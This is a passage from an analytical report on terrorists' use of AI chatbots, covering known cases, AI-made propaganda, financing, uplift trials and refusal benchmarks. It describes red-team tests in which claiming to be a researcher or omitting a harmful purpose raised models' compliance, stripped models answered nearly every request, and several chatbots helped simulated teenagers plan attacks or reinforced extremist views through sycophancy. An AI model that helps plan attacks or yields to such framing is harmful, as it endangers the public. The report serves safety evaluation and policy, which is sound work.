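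ChatGPT's dominance in this list may reflect its popularity rather than weaker safeguards. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, call ChatGPT the fastest consumer application to reach 100 million users and note that its name has become synonymous with AI. If would-be attackers choose chatbots much as everyone else does, most of them will choose ChatGPT. Comparing products' safeguards fairly would require the number of cases per user for each product, and even that would be unreliable with so few cases. Tech Against Terrorism's figure of at least 11 tools suggests that a list of the best-known cases understates the variety of tools used.

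In every case in the table where investigators named a product, it was a hosted service. No case is known to have involved an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. For now, measures aimed at hosted services would therefore reach most of the documented misuse.

That does not show that attackers avoid local models. The unnamed products in the Palm Springs and Montreal cases could have been local, and police would learn of a local model only by examining the computer it ran on. Local use could be rare, or it could be common among people police are least likely to catch.

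### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

Investigators usually learn that someone used a chatbot from a seized phone or laptop, or from records they request from a company once they have a suspect. Cases go uncounted when the user deletes his history, uses another person's account or never comes to police attention. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless users and people who died or were arrested at the scene.

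People whom a chatbot refused are even harder to find. Black Eagle Group's *Intelligence Brief // THREAT-INTEL-2026-004* (2026) points out that public records contain no trace of people who asked about explosives, were refused and gave up. The brief is a minor source, but its reasoning is sound, and it means that a refusal rate calculated from known plots is unreliable. Suppose that 100 people ask for help, a chatbot refuses 90, and all 90 give up. If police later catch the other ten, the chat logs from those cases will make it look as though the chatbot always complied. Only the developer, which can also see the refused requests, could calculate the true rate.

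Details also take a long time to come out, as in the Montreal case. The OECD entry on Delhi dates from May 2026, six months after the bombing. Counts for recent months will therefore be too low, and an apparent decline in late 2026 could disappear once the trials begin.

An apparent rise in cases can also be misleading. Broekaert and Webber's title refers to a surge in 2025, and DW quotes their outlet, Militant Wire, on a notable increase that year. Some of the increase is surely real, and some reflects the growing popularity of chatbots. But after the Las Vegas case, police and journalists also had a reason to look for chatbot use in every new case. Detectives may now write "ChatGPT" in reports where they would once have written "internet research".

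The sample of known cases probably understates how many attackers use chatbots, because much of that use stays hidden. But it can also make chatbots look more important to the attacks than they were, since the news media report the use of ChatGPT but rarely that of a library book or a YouTube video. Courts could correct part of this by releasing the defendant's questions, the chatbot's replies and his ordinary search history, with dangerous details removed. Researchers could then check whether he had already found the same information elsewhere.

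## Propaganda, recruitment and fundraising

ICCT's count of plots does not include sympathisers who only make or spread propaganda. Their requests are harder for a chatbot company to block than a question about explosives, because a translation, a cartoon or an appeal for donations usually looks harmless on its own. Most of the useful levers therefore belong to the platforms that spread the material and the banks that move the money.

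### How supporters make propaganda with AI

Generative tools can take over most stages of a propaganda outlet's work. A chatbot drafts or translates the text, a speech generator reads it aloud, and an image or video generator produces the pictures or a synthetic newsreader. CSIS notes that extremist groups once needed printing presses, translators and clandestine distributors to do the same work.

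Islamic State supporters began using AI to make still images in about 2023, according to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. By February 2024, GNET had collected 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced images from pro-Islamic State accounts. After the group attacked Moscow's Crocus City Hall concert venue in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video news bulletin with a synthetic presenter. Other supporters argued over whether they could use a tool trained on unbelievers' data, and later bulletins blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on imitating living beings.

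Official encouragement came later and was clumsy. In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State's Khorasan branch, which is based in Afghanistan and Pakistan, declared using AI a personal religious duty, then retracted this as a mistake. The magazine's practical advice included asking a chatbot for halal business ideas, such as a modest fashion company. Broekaert and Clarke think this fits the group's usual pattern of supporters experimenting first and the organisation approving afterwards.

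CSIS cites a report that at least one al-Qaeda affiliate offered workshops on AI-made visual propaganda and a guide to radicalising recruits with chatbots. Evidence on far-right propaganda is less specific. Blasiak (2025), in *Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond*, lists extremists' uses of AI to translate manifestos, create images and disguise material from moderators, but does not separate them by ideology. Blasiak judges that most such use was still exploratory.

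### How many people see it

The best recent counts come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. Over six months, its staff searched TikTok for jihadist attackers' names and related hashtags, and followed the platform's recommendations. ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) describes 150 AI-made videos from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. Most of the formats are ordinary internet jokes. Zahran Hashim, who led the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, appears as a DJ, a pianist and a football fan. One user remade an Islamic State execution video with characters from the cartoon *SpongeBob*.

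Only some of the people who made these videos support a jihadist group. ISD also found people who admire mass killers and celebrate attacks on Christians, and trolls who mainly want attention. The 5.4 million views are therefore a poor estimate of Islamic State's audience, especially since a view may last only seconds.

Propaganda made without AI still does well. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026) analysed 500 accounts, channels and websites linked to Islamic State in December 2025 and January 2026. Supporters were using AI to turn articles into audio, produce newscasts and make new videos of dead ideologues. But one Bengali-language Facebook account gained 359,000 views in a month from eight excerpts of official videos, or about 45,000 each. The AI-made TikTok videos averaged about 36,000. The platforms differ and neither sample is random, so these averages cannot be used to rank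 the two kinds of propaganda, but they provide no evidence that AI attracts a larger audience.

Broekaert and Clarke likewise see little evidence so far that AI-made propaganda and translation have increased audiences, recruitment or violence. They add that even a few extra recruits could be deadly. That is true, but an effect that small would be nearly impossible to detect.

### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that preach

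Propaganda alone rarely turns a sympathiser into an attacker. *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI* (Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues, 2026) summarises academic research as showing that people who join a group and act for it often need encouragement from another person. A chatbot might provide some of that encouragement, either by accident, through sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with users to please them), or because somebody built it to promote an extremist worldview.

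*Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, an ISD study by Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), tested both possibilities. Two analysts talked separately to ten chatbots about antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant ideas. They played users at three stages: curious, already convinced, and wanting to act. The 180 conversations ran for ten exchanges each, producing 1,800 responses. The analysts scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). They classed responses scoring 4 or more as higher-risk, meaning that they at least clearly reinforced harmful beliefs.

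| Chatbot | Type | Average risk score | Higher-risk responses (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab's Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

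Arya belongs to Gab, a social network that many far-right extremists use. The chatbot often added antisemitic or xenophobic ideas that the analyst had not raised. The other nine chatbots together produced 54 higher-risk responses, or one in 30. The most common fault in higher-risk responses was support for a conspiracy theory. Even Arya argued against violence and recommended legal political action. However, IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI encouraged violence seven times in a separate test about planning attacks.

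Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, averaged 2.0, against 1.5 for the mainstream general-purpose products. This difference may be weaker evidence about the products than it seems, because there were only three companions and one of them scored better than Gemini and Meta AI. ISD also configured the companions as loyal, edgy and non-judgemental, which makes them less likely to object to a user's opinions. Real users can choose these traits too, so the set-up is realistic, but it doesn't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the settings.

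Average risk among the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 in the first exchange to 2.1 in the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations Nomi rejected an extremist narrative early on but had adopted it by the end. Part of the increase may come from the analysts, who were told to press harder wherever a chatbot validated something harmful, as an angry user might. Whatever the cause, a safety test that stops after one question would miss this increase.

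None of this measures how such conversations affect real users, because the analysts were acting. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data connecting such exchanges to real-world action. In December 2025 GNET knew of only one confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise himself towards political violence, with a possible second case before the French courts. In the confirmed case, Jaswant Singh Chail set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle in 2021. He had a long relationship with a Replika "girlfriend" and came to believe that she was an angelic being guiding him. The chatbot affirmed his fantasy without explicitly advocating terrorism. Delusion and political motive are hard to separate in his case.

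In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe a benchmark that will run long conversations between chatbots and simulated users. A panel that includes practitioners who help people leave violent extremism will check whether the scenarios are realistic. Windeler and Rice planned to publish results in 2026. The benchmark should allow fairer comparisons between products, but it cannot show whether chatbots radicalise people, because its users are simulated.

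### Fundraising

There is even less evidence on terrorist financing. In February 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published Blazakis's *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a briefing on how terrorists might use language models to raise, move and hide funds. Blazakis compared the published rules of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then tried two prompts on each company's chatbot.

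OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit the relevant conduct. According to Blazakis, OpenAI relies on broad categories, while Anthropic combines general terms with a detailed usage policy and reserves the right to report people who try to get around its controls. He considers Google's rules the most specific because they cite particular American laws on money laundering and sanctions and include a promise to stop fraudulent transactions. That language would suit a payments business better than a chatbot, and Google's Gemini shares its name with an unrelated cryptocurrency exchange, so Blazakis may have used the wrong company's terms. This part of his comparison should be checked against Google's own terms before anyone relies on it.

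The first prompt was an open request for material to promote Hamas's financial needs. The second, supposedly for a novel, was a request for businesses in a New Jersey county that could launder drug money. All three chatbots refused both. This was a very easy test, as Blazakis recognises, and the second prompt wasn't about terrorism. A real terrorist fundraiser would pose as a charity rebuilding homes or cultural sites, and a chatbot that helped with the appeal would be doing the same work it does for thousands of genuine charities.

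Blazakis found few confirmed public examples of terrorists using AI for financing and calls his recommendations preparatory. Alexe (2026) sounds more alarmed in *Agentic Smurfing*. She writes that by late 2025 Islamic State's Khorasan branch and fundraising networks linked to Hamas had begun adapting their cryptocurrency fundraising to more automated, high-frequency laundering, and that AI agents could split large donations into many tiny transfers. The two accounts are compatible because simple software can also split payments automatically, so rapid small transfers do not show that anyone used a language model.

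Older funding channels remain important. Davis's *Terrorist Use of Hybrid Threat Finance Networks* examined 1,150 records and concluded that terrorists add digital assets to cash, banks and hawala (informal money transfers through brokers) rather than replacing them. CSIS expects AI to help terrorist groups raise money mainly through fraud, such as fake charities and scam messages, but thinks they will usually be worse at it than professional criminals.

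Blazakis wants banks to look more closely at unknown charities that raise money for conflict zones, and to watch for sudden rises in donations after violent events. Banks can do both without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote an appeal. Donations to genuine relief campaigns also rise after violence, so a sudden rise can justify a closer look but not an automatic block.

### What works against newly generated material

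The main shared defence against terrorist videos is hash matching. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that software computes from a file. When one technology company identifies a terrorist video, it can add the hash to a common database, such as the one the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs. Other companies can then find copies without sharing the video itself. Some kinds of hash tolerate small changes, but none will match a newly generated video, because no one has entered its hash yet. Once a moderator enters it, a terrorist group's supporter can easily generate another video. ISD found cartoon versions of official propaganda that could evade moderation in this way.

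Cosgrove and colleagues therefore call existing hash sharing insufficient. They want companies to also exchange web links, patterns of account behaviour and known edits, with audits and a means of appeal to protect lawful speech. But Ayad found official Islamic State videos on Facebook with the group's branding still visible. Hash matching is designed to catch such material, so platforms could remove a good deal of propaganda by applying it properly.

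A provenance mark is a hidden watermark or cryptographic signature that the company running a generator adds to each image, video or text. Platforms can later check for it. Marks have an advantage over hashes because new material can carry one from the moment someone creates it. But a mark shows only that AI made the item, which is also true of many advertisements and jokes. Marking also depends on the toolmaker's cooperation, and GNET has documented a pro-Islamic State user who spread translated propaganda with an open-source tool. Blazakis recommends marks as a way to trace coordinated campaigns, while Blasiak thinks watermarking has limited value unless the public also learns to judge what it sees. Neither measures how much terrorist material marks would catch.

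Companies that run video generators could act earlier. Some of the dance videos that ISD found came from two commercial services, PixVerse and Viggle. They could refuse to animate the faces of notorious attackers, though this would also block some satire and news. The restriction would do little about videos of obscure fighters, but a few famous killers dominate the genre.

TikTok could also stop recommending such videos, since its recommendations helped to spread them. After ISD's researchers watched five, their accounts began receiving similar ones without further searching. A platform can stop recommending a type of video without first deciding whether each example is illegal. This is less drastic than removal, which risks taking down lawful material, especially under tight deadlines. Blasiak points to a French law with strict removal deadlines that was struck down for overreach.

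Removing accounts has an immediate but probably temporary effect. Of the 71 TikTok accounts, 42 were still active on 2 September 2026 and none on 8 September, the day ISD published its findings. Islamic State has long prepared its supporters for such losses. Ayad quotes a video in which the group tells them to open three new accounts for every one that a platform closes.

Databases and marks do little against radicalising conversations with chatbots, which are private and different each time. The developer has to change how the chatbot behaves or offer the user help. Broekaert and Clarke report that in April 2026 the start-up Throughline announced a service for OpenAI that would direct users who show signs of radicalisation to support from people and chatbots. A developer that wants its chatbot to promote extremism has no reason to adopt such a service, and Dukić and colleagues warn that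 British online safety law does not cover many standalone chatbots. App stores could still limit the reach of extremist personas. Apple and Google banned Gab's social media app in 2017, but both accepted its chatbot app in February 2026.

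## How much help the models give beyond a web search

Researchers measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond ordinary public sources, by setting the same task with and without the model and grading the results for completeness and accuracy.

Researchers can give both groups the same number of hours and compare the quality of their work, or set a standard and record who reaches it first. The choice matters because a model that saves a plotter a week of reading helps him, but an experiment that gives everyone two months and counts only who finishes could miss that help. The GAO's auditors described this kind of help when they reported that the information in their chatbot plans was not new but was quicker to put together.

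### Comparing answers with search results

Tech Against Terrorism devised a way to compare models with web search without human participants. For a pilot benchmark in July 2026, it sent harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Software ran the equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a comparable period. The graders then scored how far each model's answer went beyond that baseline. They also checked the accuracy of answers to CBRN requests.

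Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what the web search returned. Nine of those 15 gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

Each model gave about 90 responses on average, and a single failure was enough for it to be counted, so a model that failed once counts the same as one that failed thirty times. Two of the 27 were also stripped models, which nobody would expect to pass. The count is still useful to a developer, because one good set of instructions may be all an attacker needs, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary request would succeed. The result also depends on the quality of the search, because every model would look more dangerous than it is if the software searched badly.

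Even a perfect comparison would assess only a text. Trials with human participants can partly show whether a beginner could understand the text, notice a missing step and use it.

### What novices achieved in controlled trials

Early trials found that models gave little help beyond a web search. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over internet access. It also describes a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

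By early 2025 the models had become much better at written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody yet knew whether a model that did well on such tests would help a beginner do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Staff gave neither group any technical teaching.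 Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which together served as a proxy for producing a virus.

This is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people in either group finished. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit. People with models also got further through the procedures and completed one task about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong materials for another task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

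*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a survey of 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted completion rates of 12 percent with the internet alone and 27 percent with a model. Compared with the actual results, they overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much a model would help, which is a reason for caution about assessments that rely on expert opinion of what an attacker could achieve.

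The gains were much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

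One exception was a long virology task in which both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. The model gave no advantage there, with average scores of 0.53 with it and 0.58 without. Zhang and colleagues think that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may have come from helping participants find the right source and extract the answer. This evidence is tentative because some models refused parts of the task and participants didn't see one section of the instructions.

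The results of the two trials are reasonably consistent. Models already help beginners a lot with tasks completed on a computer, but much less with tasks that need practised manual skill. Neither trial covered guns, knives or simple bombs, so the best measurements of uplift are for a kind of attack that terrorists almost never attempt.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear plans

Amazon's researchers tested a wider range of weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans, each in one of the four CBRN areas. Some worked with an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts who didn't know which plans involved the model graded each stage for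 accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the researchers retested it.

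The chemical result shows that grading a model's answers can give a misleading picture of how much it helps. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 percent of chemical cases, slightly more than in radiological ones, yet the chemical plans did not meet the standard for material uplift. Evidently, either participants with only the internet did nearly as well, or those with the model could not turn good instruction into a much better plan. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the estimated chances of success are expert opinions, and similar judgements proved too optimistic about Active Site's novices.

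### What developers conclude about their own models

Such trials used to be rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running a trial, which had eight to ten people in each group. More developers now publish trials, but small samples remain a problem.

Reflection AI, an American developer, released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as "Limited". For the biological assessment, 20 people without a science background spent five hours planning a laboratory task relevant to a biological weapon. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero.

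Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't establish that because no group worked with the internet alone. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, which is sensible when comparing averages, but for terrorism the main concern is the rare person who does unusually well with a model.

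The "Limited" rating is also relative. It means Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models, so a developer could give its model that rating even if all such models had become dangerous.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are more capable. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and the general public gets Fable, the more restricted version. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It judges "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

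Anthropic has become less confident about that upper limit. In June, it called the same judgement about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it placed Claude Opus 5 at the lower level too.

The CB-1 judgement is compatible with Active Site's results, because that trial used models from mid-2025 and could not rule out a substantial benefit. Anthropic's judgement is also a cautious decision about safeguards rather than a measurement of the model's effect on people in a laboratory, so it is a good reason to protect the model but weaker evidence that an untrained plotter would succeed with it.

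### The sceptics and Hadley's reply

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security scholars at Coventry University, argued in May 2026 that people often overstate the danger from generative AI. Drawing on earlier research, they say a technology's appeal to terrorists depends on what it can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and what effect it has. They therefore expect attackers to keep choosing tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and familiar. They think AI makes research and propaganda more efficient, but they see little evidence that it transforms what terrorists can do.

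Their best evidence is historical. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. Western leaders later warned of devastating cyber-attacks by terrorists, but no one has confidently traced a destructive cyber-attack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers killed people with knives and vehicles. Broekaert and Clarke similarly complain of technological determinism in terrorism research, which tends to portray extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology.

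Glazzard and his colleagues also worry that spending money and attention on imagined catastrophes leaves less for more likely threats, and that public alarm can push governments into bad decisions. They give the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example, because fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was part of the case for it.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists want something cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer suits them almost perfectly, because no company can monitor its use or withdraw it. He also thinks the comparison with web search leaves out the effect of a long conversation, in which a model's replies may correct a mistake, settle a doubt and make the project seem worth pursuing.

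Hadley is right that the sceptics' criteria don't exclude AI. Their article also appeared two months before Juelich's study of Boko Haram. But Hadley's ideal tool doesn't quite exist yet. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, and the models that fit on one are weaker. Hadley acknowledges this barrier and points out that somebody could run a large stripped model as a service for others. Users would then not need their own hardware, but the police could look for the operator.

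The evidence so far supports the sceptics' view that the models have not been transformative, but it also supports Hadley's view of the direction of change. Even a model that only makes attackers more efficient, by saving time and preventing mistakes, may let some attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed.

### Conventional and mass-casualty attacks

A small improvement across many ordinary attacks can matter as much as a remote chance of a catastrophe. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison.

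Suppose that 100 people plan conventional attacks, that a model raises their success rate from 5 to 8 percent, and that each successful attack kills four people. The model adds three expected successful attacks, or 12 expected deaths. Now suppose that the model raises one other plotter's chance of killing 20,000 people by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 20 expected deaths, so the single plotter seems to deserve priority.

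The ranking depends almost entirely on the 0.1 percent.

| Added chance of killing 20,000 (invented) | Expected extra deaths | Compared with 12 from conventional attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 2 | One-sixth |
| 0.06 percent | 12 | Equal |
| 0.1 percent | 20 | Nearly double |
| 1 percent | 200 | About 17 times |

No existing method can tell the first three rows apart. If the true chance were 0.1 percent, researchers would need to observe about 3,000 realistic attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Active Site's trial had 77 people in its model group. The conventional estimate is also uncertain, because reliably detecting a rise from 5 to 8 percent would take roughly 1,000 people in each group. If the true rise were only from 5 to 6 percent, the model would add four expected deaths instead of 12.

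Two people can therefore agree about every published trial and still want opposite priorities if one thinks mass-casualty terrorism is nearly impossible for novices and the other thinks it is very difficult. The number of expected deaths also doesn't show how many a measure could prevent. In this example, a safeguard that prevented half of the added conventional deaths would save six lives on average, while one that cut the mass-casualty risk by a tenth would save two, even though the mass-casualty threat accounts for more expected deaths.

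### Levers for present models and for stronger ones

Measures against conventional attacks can start now, because existing chatbots can already help with research, troubleshooting and planning, and known plotters have asked them to. Refusals, account monitoring and controls on explosive ingredients all address that use. These measures are justified by the modest extra help that chatbots give to many people, so they should place little burden on the millions of users who ask innocent questions.

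Safeguards against known CBRN weapons are also already justified. Amazon found material radiological uplift before it changed its model, and Anthropic treats its strongest models as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. Laboratory skill still seems to be a large barrier for beginners, so it is worth controlling access to dangerous materials as well as to the models' answers.

Other levers depend more on how model capabilities are likely to develop. Restricting a model to vetted scientists because it might help design new weapons, or withholding its weights altogether, seriously hinders legitimate research. To justify either measure, governments and developers need evidence of a specific dangerous ability, and they can set capability thresholds in advance. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials about every six months,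 because long studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It also recommends piloting trials with experts, whom models may help in different ways.

GovAI also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them. A company that hosts its model can then turn on a stronger filter the day the results arrive, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide on safeguards before release.

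## Which developers' models refuse and which assist

Developers' models differ widely in how often they refuse requests from would-be attackers, and two projects compared them in 2026. In March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten popular chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism ran its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July and again, on many more models, in October.

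### The July pilot

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed, from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The organization has listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and it tested 26 of them. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal. The supposed user said he wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

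The models refused fully in 57 percent of the nearly 2,500 responses. In another 15 percent they hedged but complied, so counting warnings as refusals would raise the refusal rate to 72 percent. According to DW, 32 percent of responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

More than half of the models gave at least one such answer, so some accounts are wrong to report "a third of responses" as "a third of models".

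The average also includes two models with their safeguards removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts and "complied" means much the same as "gave usable help", the models with their original safeguards gave usable answers about 27 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for all models.

Refusals depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those involving edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and about planning with AI agents. If the pilot spread its prompts evenly, there were about 95 responses per subject, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

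The low refusal rate for edged weapons is of limited concern because an attacker with a knife needs little advice. The rate for improvised chemical weapons is harder to excuse because developers concentrate their safety tests on CBRN threats. They may have trained their models to recognise the best-known chemical weapons but neglected cruder ones.

The models ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. A model from the Chinese developer MiniMax was close behind. The two stripped models and two models from the French developer Mistral ranked lowest. With about 90 responses per model, a measured refusal rate could easily be off by ten percentage points, so the order of the top three is unreliable.

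### The effect of stated intent

When the supposed user claimed to be doing research instead of admitting a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent, although the technical content of the request stayed the same. DW reports a rise from 32 to 42 percent, which understates the effect because 32 percent is the average of all three versions of the request.

The release doesn't give a rate for the neutral prompts, which state no harmful purpose, but it would be about 37 percent if the three versions were equally common and averaged 32 percent. Most of the increase would then come from leaving out the harmful purpose, and only a little from claiming to be a researcher. This estimate is rough, and Tech Against Terrorism could replace it by publishing the actual figure.

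If saying that a request is for research persuades a model to help, developers could ask people to prove that they are researchers before their models answer sensitive questions. But checking credentials would achieve little if requests that give no reason work nearly as well, unless the model also refused everyone else.

The 17 percent is in some ways the worst result, because the user had announced that he meant harm. Part of the figure again comes from the stripped models; without them it would be nearer 11 percent. Refusing such requests would hardly affect legitimate users. A sensible rule would treat a threat as a good reason to refuse even an ordinary question, but would give no weight to claims of good intent, such as being a researcher, because anyone can type them.

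### The October run

Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five of the models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Some prompts opened with "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm", according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

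This is a strict standard. A model that fully answers one in 200 mass-casualty requests would have about a 39 percent chance of failing a test with 100 such requests, however well it did on everything else. The failure rate will therefore rise if testers add more questions.

All the models whose safeguards had been removed failed, according to *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu carried by The Express Tribune. The headline of Anadolu's Turkish story, *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), wrongly applies the three-in-five figure to those models alone. The figure covers the whole sample, including models with their safeguards intact.

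The number of stripped models in that sample greatly affects the failure rate among the others. That rate would be about 53 percent if 20 of the 130 models were stripped, for example, and 35 percent if 50 were.

The July and October figures measure different things, so they don't show that models got worse. The July figure of a third is a share of responses, while the October figure is a share of models, and the October run also used a larger sample and a different pass mark. Identifying a trend would require the same questions and scoring for models that appeared in both runs.

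The October coverage is also only of limited help in comparing developers. The Express Tribune gives a score for just one unmodified model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that scored 97 before someone removed its safeguards. Meta replied that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful uses. The July pilot remains the better source for ranking developers on terrorism specifically.

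Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremists had used the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. This finding presumably covers only the particular versions tested, many of which few people would use. The organisation's own tracker includes cases involving ChatGPT, so terrorists and extremists don't avoid the major developers' products.

### The Killer Apps test

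CCDH and CNN tested finished products, whereas the pilot mostly covered models that other companies can build into products. The CCDH and CNN researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, they worked through 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations and synagogue bombings.

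The supposed teenager first showed an interest in violence, then asked about targets and weapons. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the prompts included racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships). A chatbot could therefore infer his intent, although he might never state it as bluntly as in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

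| Product | Help with the attack | Discouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Refused 68% | 76% of responses |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused 54% | Not reliable |
| ChatGPT | Assisted 61% | Occasional |
| DeepSeek | Assisted in over half | Occasional |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | Assisted in over half | Not reliable |
| Character.AI | Assisted in over half | Not reliable; encouraged violence seven times |
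| Meta AI | Assisted 97% | Not reliable |
| Perplexity | Assisted 100% | Not reliable |

The refusal rates come from CCDH's key findings, reproduced in the blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. Engadget reports that, on average, the ten chatbots assisted the user in 75 percent of responses and discouraged the user in 12 percent. Most of the discouragement came from Claude, and the other nine averaged only about 5 percent.

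ChatGPT assisted in 61 percent of responses, well below the average of 75 percent, though Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* names it among the most willing to help. For the average to be that high, the five products with no exact figure in the table must together have assisted in more than 80 percent of their responses. Harici also attributes to ChatGPT an answer about bomb-making that CCDH attributes to Gemini.

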